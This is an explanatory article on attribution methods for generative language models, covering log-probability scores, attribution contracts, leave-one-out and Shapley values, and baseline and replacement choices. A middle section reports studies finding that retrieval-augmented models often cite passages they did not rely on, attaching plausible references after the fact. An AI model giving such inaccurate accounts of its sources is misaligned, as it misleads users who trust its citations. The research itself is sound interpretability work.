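# Attribution methods for explaining the outputs of generative sequence models

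## What is being explained when a model generates a sequence?

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. They give a score to each word, sentence, document or other part, and these scores are usually shown as coloured highlights over the text. Researchers have only fairly recently applied these methods to generative sequence models, which produce text, DNA or protein sequences. Large language models are the best-known kind. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) tests three uses: checking whether a generated statement is accurate, cutting a long context down to the parts that matter for a question, and detecting text that an attacker has planted to steer the answer.

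Most of the underlying ideas come from work on classifiers, which assign an input to one of a set of categories. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining by Removing*, grouped many explanation methods under the principle of simulating a feature's removal and measuring how much influence it had. This principle leaves many choices open. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed 105 works and concluded that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a ranking of features needs to come with the assumptions behind it. For a generative model, these include an assumption about what counts as "the output", which is not simple to state.

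### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and may be a single letter in a DNA model. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is about 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities.

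The software running the model picks a token from this distribution, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the likeliest. It appends that token to the context and runs the model again, a loop that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as autoregressive, left-to-right generation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

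log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of the token at position t, given the prompt and every response token before it. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.4 and a score of −0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916 nats. Scores are never above zero, and a drop of about 0.69 nats means the probability has halved.

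A model needs one step per token to generate text, but it can score a finished text much faster. One forward pass, a single run of the model over a complete sequence, gives the log-probability of every token in it (*Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, 2026). Attribution methods usually take advantage of this by keeping the model's original response, altering the input, and rescoring the same words. The unchanged output is called the fixed response, and the sum above, taken over its tokens, is its log-likelihood score. Having the model write a new answer after each alteration would be slower, and someone would also have to decide how much "1997" differs from "It launched in 1997".

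### Outputs that become inputs

A classifier returns a label that never re-enters the model, so the label is never an input that could receive credit. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) describe the practical difference between classifiers and generators in *Inseq*, a software toolkit for attribution in sequence generation. Attribution for a classifier takes one step and gives one score per input token, while attribution for a generator gives a matrix with a score for every input at every generated position. The list of inputs grows with the response because each generated token is fed back into the model.

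An example from Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, makes the difficulty concrete. The prompt is: Translate to French: "The dog is black." The model responds "Le chien est noir." Treating each French word as one token and leaving out the full stop, the score of the response is

log p(Le | x) + log p(chien | x, Le) + log p(est | x, Le chien) + log p(noir | x, Le chien est)

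The word "chien" is the target of the second term. In the third and fourth terms, it is part of the condition, to the right of the bar, along with the prompt. The generated prefix is the text that a model has already produced and now takes as input.

Both the prefix "Le chien est" and the word "black" in the prompt help explain "noir", but the prefix explains its form and "black" explains its meaning. After "Le chien est", the next word is likely to be an adjective or something like one, and because "chien" is masculine, it has to be "noir" and not "noire". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter because the prefix received credit.

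Analysts sometimes want to examine text that the model itself generated. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, attribute reasoning models' final answers to the "thoughts" the models write before answering. A statement in the answer often condenses a long passage of these thoughts, which attribution to the question alone would miss.

### The five choices of the Attribution Contract

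Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a contract, a statement of five choices that together define the question being answered. The analyst names the score (a logit, a probability, a log-probability), what stays fixed during the analysis, the target output, the generation process, and the features eligible to receive credit. Three contracts are natural for the translation example, all of which assume left-to-right generation.

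| Contract | Score | What stays fixed | Target | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | "noir" | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | "noir" | prompt only |
| Span-level | summed log-probability of the French sentence | the French sentence | the French sentence | prompt only |

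In Nguyen's illustration, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the local contract and to "black" under the prompt-conditioned contract, even though the model, prompt, response and attribution method are the same.

The model still uses a fixed token at its actual value in the forward pass, but the method never alters that token and assigns it no credit. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the scores therefore divide up only what the prompt adds once "Le chien est" is already in place. They leave out whatever the prompt did to bring about those three words. The span-level contract includes that contribution, because its sum has a separate term for the effect of "dog" on "chien".

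The generation process matters most for models that do not write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills in positions over several denoising steps, in no set order, so there is no next token to explain. For a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", Nguyen separates three questions: what shaped a particular half-finished state, which denoising stage committed the output to Paris, and which words of the prompt led to Paris in the end. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses the first kind of question with a score that closely resembles the autoregressive one. The score at a given step is the summed log-probability of target tokens at selected positions, and the comparison case masks the prompt but keeps the tokens generated so far. The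 same prompt word can therefore have a different score at each step.

A contract does not determine which question is worth asking. Nguyen leaves that to the application, and the list of settings is open-ended. A contract is mainly useful for avoiding misleading comparisons. Two methods that disagree may address different questions, in which case comparing them shows little about which is better.

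### Sources, ablation and the leave-one-out score

Most methods for attributing a response to its prompt use the same few terms. A source is any part of the input that can receive credit, such as a token, a sentence or a document, and the analyst chooses how large each source is. An ablation is a run of the model with one or more sources removed or replaced. The value function v(S) is the score of the fixed response when only the sources in the set S are present. It is hard to decide what should count as removing a piece of text, and different choices give different values of v.

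A small invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Someone asks a model when the Cassini space probe was launched and supplies three sentences. Sentence A gives the launch year. Sentence B says that the probe left Earth in October 1997. Sentence C concerns its orbit. The model responds "1997". Scoring that response under every combination of sentences gives these values:

| Sentences present | v(S) in nats | Probability of "1997" |
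|---|---|---|
| none | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| A | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| C | −4.6 | 0.010 |
| A and B | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| A and C | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| B and C | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | −0.2 | 0.82 |

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out: ablate one source, keep all the others, and record how far the score falls. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it for a response R, a query Q and a context C as log p(R | Q, C) minus log p(R | Q, C without the source). It takes one forward pass for the full context and one more for each source. For the Cassini sentences:

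- A: v(ABC) − v(BC) = −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6
- B: v(ABC) − v(AC) = −0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.2
- C: v(ABC) − v(AB) = −0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.1

Together the three sentences raise the score from −5.0 to −0.2, a gain of 4.8 nats. Their leave-one-out scores add up to 0.9, which leaves 3.9 nats unaccounted for.

They belong to A and B jointly. Either sentence alone is nearly enough to produce "1997", so removing just one lowers the score only slightly. Removing both lowers it by 4.4 nats, from −0.2 to −4.6, although their separate scores add up to only 0.8. Adding each sentence on its own to an empty context overestimates their effects instead: A gains 4.5, B 4.0 and C 0.4. These gains add up to 8.9, far more than the gain from adding all three together.

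Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference in score between the full input and a baseline input that represents the absence of the sources. Leave-one-out attributions are not complete when sources overlap like this. Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over all orders of adding the sources, are complete by construction. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is also complete by construction. It scores a fixed response as a sum of log-probabilities, scores it again with every source token masked, and divides the difference among the tokens so that their shares, in nats, add up to it exactly. A share can be negative when a token makes the response less likely.

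Completeness fixes only the total attribution, and other assumptions determine how it is divided. For example, an attribution that gave all 4.8 nats to sentence C would satisfy completeness, even though it would be absurd.

Researchers disagree about whether low scores for redundant sources are a defect. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) prefer Shapley values because leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, which they consider a failure. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that a part of the context deserves credit only for information that the rest does not already contain, since otherwise anyone could inflate the importance of a claim by repeating it. Their measure, conditional mutual information, averages over possible contexts, while leave-one-out is computed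 for a single response, but both score each part with all the others present.

In their example, two people give the same directions to a café, and Sengupta and colleagues say that the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But their formal result for exact duplicates gives zero to both, because each is redundant once the other is known. The measure doesn't account for order, so it can't credit the first speaker over the second. A low score is right for someone who wants to know whether a particular sentence can be cut from a prompt, because "1997" still has a probability of 0.67 without B. But the same score would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the answer was based on, and cutting every low-scoring sentence at once could remove both copies of the only relevant fact.

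### How much depends on the choice of score

The overlap looks severe in the Cassini figures, which are in nats, but moderate on the plain probability scale. Removing A lowers the probability of "1997" from 0.82 to 0.45, a fall of 0.37. Removing B lowers it by 0.15, and removing C by 0.08. These falls add up to about 0.60 of a total rise of 0.81, or 73%, whereas in nats the same three ablations accounted for 19% of the total. The results differ because logarithms stretch out differences between small probabilities, which is where most of the joint effect of A and B lies.

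The sentences still rank in the same order, A before B before C, because the logarithm is an increasing function. The ablation that leaves the response with the lowest probability also leaves it with the lowest log-probability. Gradient-based methods don't guarantee that the order stays the same.

Nguyen tested how the choice of score affects the ranking of prompt tokens. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token through a few of many specialised blocks, answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient of the score along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. Nguyen changed only the score, using in turn the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated token. Spearman correlation, where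 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was used to compare the resulting rankings.

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These are large changes for what might look like a technical detail. The first is fairly intuitive. A logit is one token's score, while a probability also depends on the scores of the other tokens, so a prompt word that raised every logit equally would be given credit for the logit and none for the probability. The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since each is a simple function of the other. At any single input, their gradients differ only by a positive factor, the token's own probability, and would rank the prompt tokens identically.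 But that factor changes along the line from the blank input to the real one. Averaging probability gradients gives more weight to the part of the line where the token is already likely, which makes the rankings differ.

Some of the drift may be numerical error. The Integrated Gradients scores were far from complete on this model. In a run over 60 of the questions, the median gap between the summed scores and the true difference was 47%, even with 200 steps along the line. Nguyen traces this gap to the expert routing. The experiment also covers only one method, one model and short factual answers. It is good evidence that the choice of score can reorder an explanation, but weak evidence about how much reordering to expect elsewhere.

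Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) handles this case with "scalarizers", functions that map an output text to a number. The analyst must still choose which features of the text this number should reflect, and the attribution explains the number.

### Sources that caused a statement and sources that support it

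In everyday use, attributing a claim to a source means citing something that supports it, which is not what the scores discussed so far measure. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced the terms corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which identifies sources that led the model to produce it. For contributive attribution, they had training data in mind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context in a prompt, where a source is contributive if it caused the model to generate the statement.

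Support and contribution do not always coincide. If the model had memorised the Cassini launch date during training, v(none) would already be close to zero and removing all three sentences would hardly matter, but sentence A would still fully support the answer. If a model instead misreads a sentence and asserts something false, a search for supporting sources may find none in the context, whereas a contributive method can identify the misread sentence, which is more useful for fixing the error.

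The citations a model includes in its answers often fail to identify the passages it relied on. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. They reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They also described post-rationalisation, where the model produces an answer from what it learned in training and then attaches a plausible reference.

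Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a control that the earlier study lacked. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words of a cited sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the answer correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article on the actor. After the edit, the citation moved to an irrelevant plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the original article was still available. Citations moved this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the cited sentences on three datasets built from Wikipedia and for 2.9% on a fourth built from web pages, compared with zero without the planted words.

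The probe clearly shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it gives only a rough count of unfaithful citations. A citation that does not change under this edit may still have been added after the fact, and one that moves may originally have pointed to the right passage. A more direct way to test the printed citation, as a hypothesis about v, is to ablate the cited passage, keep the sentence fixed, and see whether the sentence's score falls. Even then, a second passage with the same fact can hide the effect, as sentence B does for sentence A.

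## What should replace a part of the input that is removed?

A language model cannot process a gap, so every ablation either closes up the text around the missing source or puts something else in its place. The Cassini table gave −0.8 nats for sentences B and C but did not show what, if anything, replaced sentence A. A row of blanks, a sentence about Saturn's rings and a false claim that Cassini left in 1989 would probably each have produced a different number.

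A baseline is a single fixed replacement. If f is the score of the fixed response, x_S the sources that stay and r the baseline for the others, then the value function is v(S) = f(x_S, r). With a counterfactual distribution, v(S) is instead the average of f over many replacements. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and trace much of the disagreement between explanations to it.

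### What each replacement asks

| Replacement | What the score compares the real prompt with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a shorter prompt | grammar may break and later words change position |
| Mask or unknown token | a prompt with an unreadable word | many models never learned to read the token this way |
| Zero embedding | a prompt with an all-zero vector at this position | the vector normally belongs to no token |
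| Padding or end-of-sequence token | a prompt with a formatting marker here | the marker has another job in training |
| Blocked attention | a prompt that the model can only partly read | ordinary training contains no such holes |
| Hand-picked alternative | a prompt with one particular rival | the score depends on the rival |
| Samples from a list | a prompt with a typical item of the same kind | the item may clash with the surrounding text |
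| Text written by a language model | a prompt with something else that fits | the new text may restore the missing information |

Deletion works well for large sources such as retrieved documents, because a prompt with two documents is as ordinary as a prompt with three. But few sentences still read normally after losing a word. As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, many implementations therefore substitute another token, which keeps the length of the sequence stable.

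The substitute is often a token chosen because it has no content. For a model that reads both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words of the question with the padding token, which normally fills up short sequences, and blurs regions of the image. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. It also uses that token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, as the starting point for Integrated Gradients. These choices are convenient, but an end-of-sequence token usually marks the end of a text, so a prompt with several of them in the middle may look to the model like fragments of unrelated documents.

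The analyst can block attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position to another in the model, for the chosen token. The text keeps its words, length and order, but the model has to process it with a gap at that token's position.

### One name or many

Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, lets the analyst choose a meaningful alternative, or baseline, for each part of a prompt. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of explaining the response "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." to the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The prompt is treated as a template, with Sarah as the baseline for Dave, Seattle for Palm Coast, WA for FL, doctor for lawyer and Her for His.

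As an invented example, suppose the response scores −2.0 nats with Dave and −2.6 with Sarah. Dave's attribution is the difference, 0.6 nats, which measures the effect of using Dave instead of Sarah, including whatever the model associates with men and women. Captum also accepts a list of replacement names or a function that samples them. If Sarah, Michael, Priya and Tom give −2.6, −1.9, −2.4 and −1.9, their average is −2.2 and Dave's attribution is only 0.2. Both attributions are correct, and the first might interest someone looking for gender bias, while the second might interest someone who wants to know whether this particular name mattered.

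The same caution applies to the sign of a score. For this prompt, Miglani and colleagues report Shapley values for "Palm Coast" of 1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. If the replacement was Seattle, a city close to mountains, the negative score for hiking may be due as much to Seattle as to Palm Coast.

Replacements that are realistic on their own can still make the input unrealistic. Changing only the name to Sarah leaves the pronoun "His", and changing only the city to Seattle leaves the state as Florida. Replacing the single token "Palm" could produce the name of a town that doesn't exist. Captum can group such features so that they change together and share one score, but that score no longer separates the name's effect from the pronoun's.

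### Inputs unlike the training data

Most ablations create out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model encountered in training. Researchers have long worried that a fall in the score might reflect this unfamiliarity as well as the loss of information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this version of the worry too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the prediction to change. A model that handled the altered input differently would be a different model. They object instead that readers assume an explanation reflects what the model learned from data, when training data provide little guidance on how to treat kinds of input they don't include. On such inputs, the random starting weights and the designer's settings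 have much more influence than on familiar ones.

Replacing removed text with a mask token can make an explanation depend on an input the model never learned to handle. One example is a classifier trained to predict the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in training. Every explanation then compares the real prediction with the prediction for that token, which depends largely on how the model was initialized. This example is extreme, because masking one word in a long prompt leaves plenty of familiar text, but the same problem can affect any score whose baseline is unfamiliar to the model.

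### Testing replacements with a counterfactual generator

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual ablated inputs are and whether this matters when comparing attribution methods. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, to classify film reviews and news articles. One version was trained further on each dataset, and the other was a general instruction-following model.

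Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained separate language models, called editors, to write the replacements. In training, an editor received a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens hidden, along with the text's label, and learned to restore the original. In the test, the editor received a new text in which the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked most important were masked. It filled the gaps to suit the classifier's second-choice label. If the classifier's answer did not change, the share of masked tokens rose in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50%. A good attribution method should need fewer masked tokens to change the answer.

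An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of 200 original texts. About 1% of ordinary texts would also count as out-of-distribution by this standard. The ranges below cover six attribution methods, which select different tokens to replace. The results are for the instruction-following model.

| Replacement | Film reviews (SST-2) | News articles (AG-News) |
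|---|---|---|
| Three editors | 0.7–10.9% | 4.5–7.8% |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8% | 11.5–74.9% |
| Blocked attention | 62.6–80.9% | 50.8–79.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 85.7–98.2% |
| Unknown token | 97.3–100% | 98.0–99.9% |

On film reviews, deleting the tokens with the largest gradients made about 20% of texts out-of-distribution, while deleting those chosen by multiplying gradient and input made 84% of texts out-of-distribution. How unusual a text looks after deletion depends on which words are removed, so deletion can make a comparison between two attribution methods unfair, even before considering the classifier's answers.

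Every replacement gave figures below 4% on film reviews and below 9% on news for the version with further training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as resilience to damaged text. But they also cite evidence that such training weakens a model's general ability to recognize normal language, so the low figures could also mean that the test works poorly on this version.

The replacement also changed which attribution method seemed best. For each text, the methods were ranked by how many tokens had to change before the classifier switched its answer, and the rankings obtained with different replacements were then correlated. For the classifier with further training, all replacements gave similar rankings. For the instruction-following model, only the three editors gave closely matching rankings, while those from deletion, the two special tokens and blocked attention correlated weakly. A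 comparison of methods on a general-purpose model can therefore depend on the choice of replacement, which a results table may not mention. A test may also favour methods that use the same replacement as the test.

Even the editors gave modest results on that model. On film reviews from SST-2, leave-one-out needed changes to about 41% of tokens, compared with 44–45% when tokens were chosen at random. On news articles, no method consistently did better than chance.

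The study makes a strong case against mask and unknown tokens for models that never trained on them, though its figures need careful reading. A string of unknown tokens is improbable text almost by definition, which does not prove that the classification went wrong. The three editors were also trained the same way, so we should expect some agreement between them. An editor also does more than remove evidence. When used to make a positive review negative, it might change "a clear sense of purpose" to "a clear lack of purpose". This tests whether changing the chosen words can reverse the answer, but removing them might have a much smaller effect. The method is also harder to apply to generative models because it needs a second label as a target, and an open-ended response has none. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification.

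### Should the replacement fit the words that remain?

Intervening means drawing replacements without regard to the parts of the input that stay, such as picking a name at random from a list even if it doesn't match a pronoun two sentences later. Conditioning means drawing only replacements that are likely given those parts, as an editor does by reading the surrounding text and choosing words that fit. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over which is right.

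Suppose that half of all prompts contain "Dave" and "his", the other half contain "Sarah" and "her", and no prompt mixes them. A model outputs 1 if the name is Dave and 0 if it is Sarah, ignoring the pronoun. We want to explain the model's output on a prompt that contains "Dave" and "his".

| Words kept | v when intervening | v when conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Dave" | 1 | 1 |
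| "his" | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Intervening keeps "his" and draws Dave or Sarah with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. Conditioning draws only names that fit "his", which here means Dave, so the output is 1.

With two words, a Shapley value averages over two orders. Under intervention, "Dave" adds 0.5 in either order and "his" adds nothing, so they receive 0.5 and 0. Under conditioning, whichever word comes first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 0.25. Leave-one-out also gives 0.5 and 0 under intervention. Under conditioning, it gives both words 0 because each can be inferred from the other, as it gives 0 to duplicated sentences.

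Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for intervening. They distinguish a fact about the world from the input to an algorithm. Names and pronouns are correlated in the world, but an analyst can give the model any combination of them, and the way to learn what one input does is to change it while holding the others fixed. In their view, a method fails if it credits a word that the model ignores. The theory behind SHAP, a popular Shapley-value package, called for conditioning, but its code approximated this by intervening. They thought the code was right and wanted to stop people from changing it to match the theory.

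The argument for conditioning is that intervening means running the model on prompts that never occur, such as one with "Sarah" and "his". The model in the example behaves sensibly on such prompts only because of its rule, while a trained network could do anything. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. Each data point had 20 features, and in the outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. A detector found every outlier, but intervening failed to give those five features the five largest scores in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditioning made far fewer errors.

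Their other argument concerns models that behave alike. A second model might read the pronoun and ignore the name, yet give the same output as the first on every prompt that occurs. Intervening would move the credit from the name to the pronoun, whereas conditioning would give each word 0.25 for both models. Frye and colleagues consider this difference important for detecting discrimination. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. Intervening gave sex a score of zero in the second version, although the model could presumably still recover much of that information from other features. Conditioning gave similar explanations for both versions.

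Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is correct because the second network has stopped responding to that input. The two camps want to know different things, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) base a compromise on this difference in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They recommend intervening when the goal is to describe a particular model and conditioning when the goal is to use a model to learn about the world.

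Two experiments support the compromise. The first used a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the scores came from intervening than when they came from conditioning, because changing a feature that the model ignores cannot lower the predicted risk. The second simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the 40, since a model that picks one gene from a correlated group may pick the wrong one. However, both experiments used linear models, which extrapolate predictably to unusual combinations of inputs, so they could not reveal the erratic behaviour that worries Frye and colleagues.

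*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that conditioning requires an additional model of how the features are related, while intervening creates out-of-distribution inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which uses knowledge of what causes what to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the debate as ongoing.

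Text makes both problems worse because words depend heavily on one another. Conditioning is easier to attempt with text, since a language model can propose words that fit a context. But if such a model rewrites sentence A of the Cassini prompt given the statement that the probe left Earth in October 1997, it may well put 1997 back. Sentence A would then appear to have contributed almost nothing. To find out which words a language model responded to, it is usually better to start by intervening on whole sentences or grouped features, because the resulting prompts are still readable and the removed information stays out.

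### Training a model to accept missing parts

Another option is to train the model on ablated inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers by adding a second copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but the classifiers became much more robust to ablated text.

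Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the same idea into a language model from the start and give a definition of faithfulness to go with it. An attribution is faithful for a stated set of interventions if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

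The Cassini scores show why the definition should include the set of interventions. Leave-one-out scores exactly match the effect of removing any one sentence, but they badly underestimate the loss when the overlapping sentences A and B are removed together. This error is separate from the question of validity, so even a perfectly familiar mask token would not fix it.

Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns by reconstructing text in which mask tokens hide some of the words, so unlike a model trained in the ordinary left-to-right way, it has seen a very large number of inputs with missing parts. When they later trained it to follow instructions, they also masked tokens in the user's prompt, specifically to keep input attribution valid.

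Steerling-8B's input scores come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. The method evaluates the model at points on the line between this embedding and the word's embedding. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole line as resembling the model's training inputs, which seems too strong. Training presents either a mask or a word, not a mixture of their embeddings, so the inputs are clearly valid at the ends of the line but doubtful between them. Replacing whole tokens with masks and rescoring would avoid this problem.

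Most of the paper's measurements concern a different part of the design, a module that routes predictions through about 33,000 labelled concepts and a larger set of unlabelled ones. After the main training stages, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the size of the model's logit contributions. The training procedure supports validity, but none of the four interpretability metrics tests whether the input scores predict the effect of masking part of a prompt, so agreement for input attributions has yet to be shown.

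On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six older open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The scaling experiments compare models with and without the concept module, so they do not measure how much the masking itself lowers performance. One episode suggests that the amount of masking affects performance. The first training run gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall about halfway through. In a short follow-up run, a uniform mix of masking levels raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 41.6%, while continued heavy masking lowered it to 28.0%.

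Training a model on masked text also pushes its scores towards those that conditioning would give. Frye and colleagues show that, for a model that predicts perfectly, conditioning gives the probability of the output given only the visible features, which is what masked training teaches a model to estimate. Given a masked name and the word "his", a well-trained model would infer that the name was Dave and answer accordingly, so the leave-one-out score of "Dave" would drop to about zero. That score would be accurate for the model trained on masked text, but it could not be applied to an ordinary model that reads the same prompt.

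## What do likelihood comparisons under substitution measure?

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses one ordinary left-to-right model both to propose substitutes for a prompt token and to score the response under each of them. Its score, a marginalised likelihood contrast, is the log-ratio of the response's probability with the actual token to its average probability over all tokens that could stand in that position. The average gives more weight to substitutes that fit the surrounding text, so this is a leave-one-out score of the conditioning kind.

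### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

Let p be the prompt, r the fixed response and w the token under study. Write p′ for the prompt with a token w′ in the same position. The score is

A = log [P(r | p) / D], where D = Σ B(w′) P(r | p′)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, including w itself. The weight B(w′) is the probability of w′ given the prompt text on both sides of it. One forward pass gives P(r | p′) for each substitute.

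The weights take more work, because a left-to-right model predicts a token only from the text before it. Bayes' rule brings in the text after it:

B(w′) = P(w′ | before) × P(after | before, w′) / Σ P(w″ | before) × P(after | before, w″)

"Before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the position, and the sum is again over the vocabulary. A substitute gets a large weight if it is likely given the earlier text and makes the later text likely. The model provides both probabilities directly.

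In an invented example, the prompt is "George Washington was the first US president. In that sentence, George's surname is", and the model responds "Washington". Each name is one token. After "George", the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.2 and all other tokens a combined 0.8. Suppose the rest of the prompt is 196 times as likely after "George Washington" as after "George" and any other token. The two products are then 0.2 × 196 = 39.2 for "Washington" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for all other tokens, so B(Washington) is 39.2/40 = 0.98.

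Suppose too that the response has a probability of 0.6 with "Washington" in the prompt and 0.01 with any other token there. Then D = 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.5882, and A = log(0.6/0.5882), about 0.02 nats. Comparing "Washington" with a single alternative, such as "Bush", gives log(0.6/0.01), about 4.1 nats, which is about 200 times as large for the same token, response and model.

### Why a predictable token cannot score high

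The low score follows from the formula. Multiply the top and bottom of P(r | p)/D by B(w). The top becomes the joint probability of the token and the response given the rest of the prompt. Dividing it by D, the probability of the response given the rest of the prompt, leaves the probability of the token once the response is also known. So

A = log [P(w | before, after, r) / B(w)]

The score is therefore also the log of the factor by which the response raises the token's probability. In the example, the response raises the probability of "Washington" in the prompt from 0.98 to 0.9997, a factor of 1.02.

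A probability cannot exceed 1, so A is at most −log B(w). If the rest of the prompt already makes a token 98% certain, its A is at most 0.0202 nats, however much the response would change without it. The next table keeps the response probabilities at 0.6 and 0.01 and changes only B.

| B(actual token) | A in nats | Ceiling, −log B | Contrast with one alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.09 |
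| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 4.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 2.30 | 4.09 |
| 0.01 | 3.63 | 4.61 | 4.09 |

A has no matching lower bound. It is negative when the response makes the token less likely, which happens when the response would have been more probable, on average, with the model's own substitutes for the token. A negative score means only that this response fits other prompts better, not that the response is bad or that the token is a mistake.

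The ceiling also depends on averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the log-likelihood scores instead, as in the value function v(S), gives "Washington" 0.02 × 4.09, or about 0.08 nats. This score is still low, but it has no ceiling, because if the other names made the response almost impossible, the average of the logs would keep falling while A stayed at 0.02. Two analysts could therefore use the same replacements and weights but report different scores because they averaged differently.

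### Is the low score a mistake?

Versions of this contrast are older than large language models and were designed to give predictable features low scores. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) applied one to image classifiers in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They replaced small patches of an image with samples that fitted the surrounding pixels, and compared the results with those from using patches of other images without regard to fit. With fitted samples, a patch scores high only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. The researchers regard easily predicted pixels as redundant, and found that fitted samples produced explanations more closely focused on the object.

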